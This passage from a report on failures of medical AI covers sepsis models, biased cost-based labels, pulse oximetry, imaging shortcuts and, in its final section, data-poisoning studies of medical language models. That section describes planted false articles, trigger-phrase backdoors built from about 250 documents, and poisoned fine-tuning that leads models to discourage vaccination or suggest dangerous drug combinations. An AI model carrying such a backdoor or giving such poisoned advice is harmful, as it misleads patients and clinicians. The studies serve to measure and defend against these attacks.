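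Whether a test was done can reveal what a doctor thought about the patient. The review by de Andrade and colleagues includes a study in which models predicted death in intensive care based only on which laboratory values were missing, with an AUROC of about 0.68. The pneumonia model similarly gave a lower risk to patients whose doctors had not measured blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble. This information is useful when doctors choose tests well, but not when a doctor overlooks someone.

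### Scoring only the predictions that could help

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's performance came from the period after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate measurement or a blood culture as the sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

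| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so an alert that came before doctors had acted was about as informative as picking a patient at random. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed one of the orders before the patient met the formal criteria. A program that raised an alert at every such order would therefore have a sensitivity of about 85% by the usual test, even though doctors had already begun to investigate or treat every patient it found.

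Leakage explains only part of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions also have less data to draw on. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, past visits and personal details but no doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The loss of later data could therefore account for more than half of the Epic model's decline, and its reliance on doctors' orders could account for much of the rest. The role of the antibiotics input remains a hypothesis, because Kamran and colleagues did not retrain Epic's model without it.

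Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and reports an AUROC of 0.65, but the results differed so much that the average is a poor guide to how the model performs at any single hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

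### Epic's reply

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. It also said their alert threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. But the threshold was within the range Epic recommended. More importantly, a different threshold would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, and a higher one would have made the model miss even more cases.

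Epic's stronger argument is that the model helped patients in practice. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes. After the 2024 study, a spokesperson again cited organisations that had published positive results with other ways of working (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

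Both findings are compatible with leakage. An alert that appears after a doctor has ordered a blood culture gives the doctor no new information, but it may still remind a busy team to start the antibiotics. That probably depends on who receives the alert and what they are expected to do. Such a reminder does little for a patient nobody suspects of having sepsis.

### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. The new version uses a more flexible method based on decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

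In 2025, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the new version independently on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using live data from August 2023 to March 2025. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients. The table gives the share of alerts that were correct at a threshold where the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

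| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors acted | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20.0% |

Excluding predictions made after doctors had begun to act lowers the new model's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so it depends far less on doctors' suspicions than the original model does. The new model also did better than the original at every site. The original ran silently in the background during the study, and its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 for predictions made before patients met the criteria.

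The scores from Epic's sepsis model are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 69.9%, it gives a usable warning for about 42% of all patients with sepsis. Patients who are that ill on arrival may be easier for staff to recognise without an alert, but the study did not test this.

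Wong and colleagues' label also has a weakness, because it counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would be labelled as not having sepsis, so missing that patient would not count against the model. This is the kind of one-sided label error described earlier, but in the test data.

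The alert threshold a hospital needed also varied. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Most alerts were false at every hospital, and staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

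By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, but more than 100 still used the original. The study measured predictions, not deaths, so it can't show whether the better model saves lives.

### Cost in place of illness

US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Many choose these patients using commercial software that predicts how much each person's care will cost in the coming year. The software predicts cost as a proxy for illness, because insurers record costs precisely and nobody records overall illness as a single number.

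*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large academic hospital. The study used the risk scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software did not use race as an input, and it passed the obvious test, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.

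The hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were more severely ill than White patients with the same score. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The model correctly predicted this lower spending, and the hospital took it as a sign of better health.

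Black patients made up 17.7% of patients above the threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold to 46.5%.

To find out whether the label was responsible, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is unusually clear evidence that the label caused the gap. The researchers also worked with the software's manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, it reduced the excess of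 chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because people with poor access to care have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The true gap may be larger than the recorded one. The study doesn't show how many patients were harmed, because doctors could still refer people to the programme and its benefit for each person is uncertain.

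### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can make the reading too high. A blood sample from an artery gives a more accurate figure, but staff take one much less often.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood samples from hospital patients. Among University of Michigan patients with oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which appear safe, the blood sample showed a level below 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. These patients were ill enough to need an arterial sample, so the rates may differ in other groups, and race is only a rough guide to skin colour.

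An oximeter error of a few percentage points can keep a patient below an alert threshold. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs and triggers an urgent review at a total of 5 or more. On its standard scale, an oxygen level of 91% or less adds 3 points, and 94% adds 1. If a patient's true level is 90% but the oximeter reads 94%, and other signs add 3 points, the total is 4 instead of 6, which is too low to trigger the review. The scoring rule is fixed and works as intended, so the fault is wrong data at the time of use.

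A model can also learn the error during training. Suppose that 90% of its training patients are White and 10% are Black, that the Michigan rates apply, and that nothing else in the data separates the two groups. For an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%, the model learns a risk of dangerously low oxygen of 0.9 × 3.6% + 0.1 × 11.7%, or about 4.4%. This is slightly too high for White patients and well under half the true figure for Black patients. If the developers also take the label from the oximeter, both groups appear equally safe, and testing doesn't reveal the error because the test labels contain it too.

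In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance proposing that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from 10. Better devices would not correct the readings in old records, which developers may continue to use to train models.

### Wrong codes in the QRISK2 calculator

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. It helped British general practitioners decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. In May 2016, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency announced an investigation into the version of QRISK2 in SystmOne, a record system that many practices use. The software had mismatched some codes in patients' records with the formula's inputs, so it could overestimate or underestimate a patient's risk. The agency said that a limited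 number of patients might be affected and that the risk to them was low. Practices had to contact patients whose treatment needed review.

Statisticians had derived the calculator's formula from past patients' records. The software in the practices applied that formula unchanged and did not learn from the people it assessed. The problem was that it used wrong data when assessing patients, as in the case of the child's weight in pounds.

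The error is still relevant to learning models because they get their inputs through the same kind of conversion table. Suppose a condition multiplies a patient's risk by about 1.5, but the table doesn't recognise its code. A man with this condition and a true risk of 12% would appear to have a risk of 8%. National guidance at the time recommended offering statins from 10%, so his doctor might not mention them.

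With a fixed formula, the supplier can correct the table and recalculate everyone's risk, but a model trained on data from the same table would also need retraining. In either case, someone has to find the patients who received a wrong estimate and check whether it changed their treatment.

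## How have image-reading systems missed disease?

Medical images, like patient records, show what doctors have already done. An X-ray can contain a tube used to treat the disease or a metal marker that only one hospital uses, and a photograph of a mole can contain a surgeon's ink. A network that relies on these features to detect disease can miss it in patients whose images lack them. Most of the evidence comes from research models, so it shows how these systems fail but not how many patients they have harmed.

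### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. This can kill if left untreated but is usually harmless once treated. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result for the same type of network. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.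 The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

A drain, like the antibiotics in the inputs of Epic's first sepsis model, appears only after a doctor has acted. Suppose a network finds 95% of cases with a drain and 50% of those without. In a test set where 80% of cases have a drain, its sensitivity would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. In an emergency department, where new patients don't have drains yet, its sensitivity would be 50%.

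The difference in AUROC doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for X-rays with drains, which could also raise the AUROC. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence, because its networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax.

A network can also miss more cases in one subgroup without using any shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested another network that detects hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, the ones doctors are most likely to need help with. The test set contained just 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure is imprecise.

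### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's share was so high partly because many of its patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. Its pneumonia labels also included X-rays for which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

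A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both sources combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH. The combined score was higher because about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.861. On X-rays from Indiana, where knowing the hospital didn't help, the network's AUROC was 0.815.

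Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal marker that staff place in the corner to show left and right. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 areas, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the marker would not have solved the problem.

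To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rate at each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two sources | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
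| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the two sources, recognising the hospital no longer helped the networks. Their score at those sources was lower, but it predicted their score in Indiana well. Unequal rates had made the networks look better in the ordinary test and perform worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its individual figures are uncertain, but the experiment is strong evidence that a pattern in the training data caused the failure.

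Performance doesn't always fall at a new hospital. Networks trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays or only on NIH X-rays did significantly worse on the other hospital's X-rays, but not significantly worse on those from Indiana. Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased* quotes the MIT researcher Haoran Zhang, who recommends that hospitals with enough data train models on their own patients. Doing so avoids the differences between hospitals, but not the differences within one. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a network trained only at Mount Sinai could still base its predictions partly on which machine took the X-ray.

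### COVID-19 models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore also distinguished patients with COVID-19 from those without it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific articles and websites, and used the ChestX-ray14 dataset for patients without COVID-19. Their networks did well on images held back from training but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

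The researchers swapped the left–right markers between images of patients with and without COVID-19 to see what the networks were using. The predicted odds of the disease rose when an image was given a marker typical of the COVID-19 images and fell when it was given one typical of the other images. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the picture also raised the predicted odds, probably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

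DeGrave and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Simpler networks failed in the same way, and so did networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where both groups of patients came from the same region. The networks still did poorly when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

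Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. Suppose 60% of COVID-19 patients at two hospitals are men, compared with 45% of the other patients. A network that recognises sex from an X-ray and uses it to predict COVID-19 will score above chance at both hospitals without recognising any sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise sex at new hospitals, and concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

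A network that uses an X-ray's source as a shortcut for diagnosis will miss sick people if a new hospital's X-rays resemble those of the healthy patients in its training data, and will raise false alarms if they resemble those of the sick patients.

### Ink on moles

The best-known experiment on skin cancer found false alarms rather than missed cancers. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin growths. They photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use. They then cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

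| Images | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 |

The same moles appeared with and without ink, so the ink very probably caused the extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with cancer because more of the melanomas in its training images had markings, but this was not confirmed. Cropping removed other surroundings along with the ink, which may explain why the cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones.

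A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation, but the same shortcut could also lead to missed cancers. If a clinic raised the alert threshold to reduce false alarms on inked moles, melanomas without ink might fall below it. The experiment didn't test this. A network could come to rely on rulers in the same way, since doctors are more likely to measure a mole that worries them.

### Under-diagnosis in under-served patients

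In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for missed disease in groups that have historically received worse care. They trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and together, with 707,626 images in total. One label, "no finding", meant that the X-ray showed no disease, and the researchers measured how often a network gave it to patients whose records listed a disease.

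In MIMIC-CXR, the collection with the most information about patients, this error was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even more common for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In ChestX-ray14, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. That collection comes from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

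The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the networks tended to rate these patients as healthier and were not simply less accurate for them. Researchers disagree about why.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect the labels were at fault. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had tested whether it worked equally well for every group. The reports could also be biased, because doctors miss some diseases more often in under-served patients.

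*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) describes another possible cause. In CheXpert, another of the three collections, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single threshold for everyone, which Bernhardt and colleagues argue would produce different error rates even if the labels were correct.

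Suppose that 8% of older patients and 16% of younger patients are healthy, and that a faint shadow is eight times as common in healthy people as in sick ones. For an older patient with this shadow, the odds of being healthy are 8/92 × 8, or about 0.70, which is a probability of 41%. For a younger patient, the odds are 16/84 × 8, or about 1.52, a probability of 60%. A network that reports "no finding" whenever the probability of being healthy is above 50% will miss every sick younger patient with this shadow but no sick older ones, even though its probabilities are correct.

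Both explanations predict more missed disease and fewer false alarms in the same group, so that pattern doesn't distinguish between them. When Stanley and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the Fujifilm mammograms, they saw the same pattern, with both sensitivity and false alarms falling for Fujifilm images.

The test data can't settle the question either, because they came from the same collections as the training data and would share any bias in the labels. Bernhardt and colleagues claim only that this test can't separate bias in the networks from bias in the data, not that the networks were fair. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also objected to the original analysis.

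The remedy depends on the cause. If disease rates are responsible, developers can choose different thresholds for different groups, but if the labels are wrong, experts may have to label the images again. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see problems with separate thresholds because small groups provide too little data to set them accurately, the number of combinations of groups grows quickly, and people don't always report their race in the same way.

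Later studies address parts of the dispute. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels in the test, so differing disease rates couldn't create a gap between them. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined rare findings in two collections and concluded that checking thresholds by group can reduce missed cases, although many remained. The second result supports the view that thresholds matter, but it doesn't rule out biased labels.

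### Do newer models still use shortcuts?

Many newer systems learn from X-rays together with the radiologists' reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models on pneumothorax by measuring whether each X-ray better matched the name of the disease or the phrase "Chest No Findings". Five of the six did better when the pneumothorax cases had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another of the study's tests. The models' performance also differed between age groups, with mostly smaller differences by sex and race. In another study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between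 women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) retested MedCLIP, one of the six models, in a different way. They left its image network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the network's output. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found in 2019. The two studies used different classifiers, so the smaller gap may not be due to MedCLIP itself. The risks predicted by the MedCLIP classifier were also too extreme.

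Flawed data make these tests less reliable. Another network had supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three labelled "no drain" contained a drain. They also found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases among the chest X-rays. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used a drain detector that was 97.1% accurate in its own test, but nobody manually checked the labels it gave to X-rays from other hospitals.

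Editing an image can show more directly what a model responds to. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds signs of one disease to a normal X-ray. In every model tested, adding one disease also changed the predicted probabilities of others. For example, adding a lung mass raised the probability that the large model Ark+ gave to every other disease. Some of these changes may not be errors, because some diseases do occur together and the program might have altered other parts of the image.

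Researchers can also build a test in which the shortcut is useless. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained models on X-rays in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the other patients had none. In the test images, drains were equally common in both groups. A model that looked only for drains would be right 75% of the time on images like the training images, but only 50% of the time in the test.

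Models that answer written questions about images can also rely on the wording of the question instead of the image. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested MedGemma, Google's medical image-and-text model, on X-rays and other scans, skin images and photographs of the retina. On the questions about scans, MedGemma was more likely to be confidently correct when the wording alone made the right answer easier to guess.

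Hao and Floresca then took images that MedGemma had classified correctly and gradually blurred them or added noise, until the model did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. MedGemma could decline to answer, but at that point it still answered in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of image and the type of degradation. A confident answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the image was clear enough to support it. Some of the answers were still correct, so the experiment doesn't prove that MedGemma ignored the images.

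## How little false text makes a medical language model unsafe?

A language model learns medicine from unlabelled text, much of it from the open web. Researchers have tested how much false text it takes to do harm by planting known amounts in training data and comparing the resulting models with models trained without it. The harmful amounts range from one part in 100,000 to more than a quarter of the data. The results differ so widely because the experiments planted different kinds of text at different stages of training and looked for different kinds of harm.

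### One part in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced some of The Pile, a public text collection that developers use to train language models, with false medical articles. They then trained new models on the altered collection. They measured the false text as a share of all training tokens, which are the words or parts of words that language models process.

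In the first experiments, the false articles covered topics from general medicine, neurosurgery or medications. The researchers chose 60 such topics, which appeared more than 14 million times in The Pile, according to TechSpot. When 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens were false, the models produced more false statements about the targeted topics and more harmful text on other medical subjects.

The researchers then tested smaller amounts of false text, this time about vaccines. With 0.01% false text, more than 10% of the answers contained wrong information, and with 0.001%, more than 7% were harmful, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a report by the news site Ars Technica. Cutting the false text by a factor of ten therefore lowered the rate of bad answers by a much smaller factor.

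Clean models also give some harmful answers, so the important figure is the increase. In *Poison the AI Well*, Tangermann quotes the paper as reporting a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content" when 2,000 false articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. This could mean an increase of 4.8 percentage points or a relative increase of 4.8%, for example from 6.9% to 7.2%.

The 4.8% increase is much more likely to be in percentage points than relative. Carew's summary for doctors gives a P value of 0.038, which means that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if the false text had no effect. Alber and colleagues judged hundreds of passages by hand. An increase of 4.8 points, from a little over 2% to a little over 7%, would reach that P value with 100 to 200 passages from each model. A relative increase of 4.8% would need tens of thousands of passages from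 each model.

On that reading, the false text roughly tripled the rate of harmful answers, but given the P value, the true increase could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 percentage points. Carew also points out that the study used only one training collection.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes small models, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In a 4-billion-parameter model, the smallest share of false text that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%. An article by NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, gives the impression that they put misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the supplement describes only models they trained themselves.

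These models also continued text rather than conversing as chatbots do. The researchers gave each one an unfinished phrase, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "risks", and people judged whether the continuation could harm a patient.

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. The false claims probably affected too few of the questions to change the scores. Models this small may also score little better than chance on medical exams, so false text could hardly lower their scores.

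### 250 documents at every size

Bigger models train on more text, so a fixed number of false documents makes up a smaller share of their training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this smaller share protects bigger models. They trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data.

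The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a secret phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this hidden response a backdoor. Souly and colleagues detected it by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the secret phrase meant the output had visibly broken down.

With 250 documents, the backdoor raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but it didn't work with 100. The table shows how small a share of the training text the 250 documents were when each model trained on the standard amount, about 20 tokens per parameter.

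| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same 250 documents affected the largest and smallest models about equally, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

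Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted text from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference if the number of planted examples stayed the same.

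A likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the secret phrase. Whenever the phrase appears in the training text, gibberish follows, and training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to predict that gibberish. Millions of pages on other subjects do little to reverse those adjustments. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on planted text to learn the backdoor. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text in their training data.

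However, the experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot give false advice about a vaccine. Clean text contains a lot about vaccines, and most of it contradicts the false pages.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less data than training from scratch, so wrong answers can easily make up a large share of it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned existing models on real patients' notes paired with answers. Some copies of each model learned from ordinary answers, and others from harmful ones that discouraged vaccination, suggested dangerous drug combinations or recommended unnecessary scans. The table shows the results for five of the models on patients' notes.

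| Model | Vaccine recommended: clean | Vaccine recommended: poisoned | Harmful drug combination: clean | Harmful drug combination: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 91.0% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

Statistical uncertainty is small compared with these effects. For GPT-4o's harmful combinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 67%.

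Yang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in a model's training data and found that harmful recommendations became more common as the share grew. They conclude that this kind of attack needs a substantial number of poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when about 75% of the examples were poisoned.

Yang and colleagues report that poisoned and clean copies of GPT-4o performed equally well on three medical benchmarks. This is mostly true, but in two of the nine comparisons the poisoned copy's score dropped by more than chance would usually produce. The copy that learned harmful drug combinations scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, compared with 67.7% for the clean copy. On MedQA, the two copies scored almost the same (80.2% and 80.8%). A developer who noticed the lower PubMedQA score would have had no reason to suspect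 that the model was making dangerous prescriptions.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tried to find what share of wrong answers in the training data makes a model dangerous in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with the share of correct answers ranging from 10% to 90% between sets. The wrong answers were either obviously wrong, such as blaming dehydration for pain after sprinting, or subtly wrong. Another language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to invented health questions.

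| Wrong examples in training | Dangerous answers after obvious errors (of about 100) | Dangerous answers after subtle errors (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 7 | 0 |
| 75% | 51 | 10 |
| 90% | 71 | 39 |

The paper is inconsistent about the first two rows. In its abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data "dramatically degrade" performance in the affected field, but in its results section the effects are insignificant. The health results are consistent with the results section on danger, since the grader found no poor or dangerous answers at either share. But by the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be up to 3% if there were none in 100, and up to 6% if there were none in 50.

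The original GPT-4o gave 92 excellent answers out of 100, and the copy trained with 10% obviously wrong data gave only 42. But the researchers didn't fine-tune a copy on entirely correct data, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop. This seems likely, because the copy trained with 25% wrong data gave about as many excellent answers (44).

The paper contains other errors. The table of health results has the caption for finance, and a table that should show misaligned behaviour after health training repeats the finance figures exactly. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, whose business includes preparing training data for AI developers. The company would benefit if developers believed that even a little bad data is dangerous.

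### Does the number of false examples matter, or the share?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 security studies, concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise medical AI systems of all the main types, however much other data the systems train on. It describes a hypothetical case in which 250 poisoned images among a million cause a radiology system to miss early lung cancers in some groups of patients. The review presents its attack scenarios as projections rather than documented incidents.

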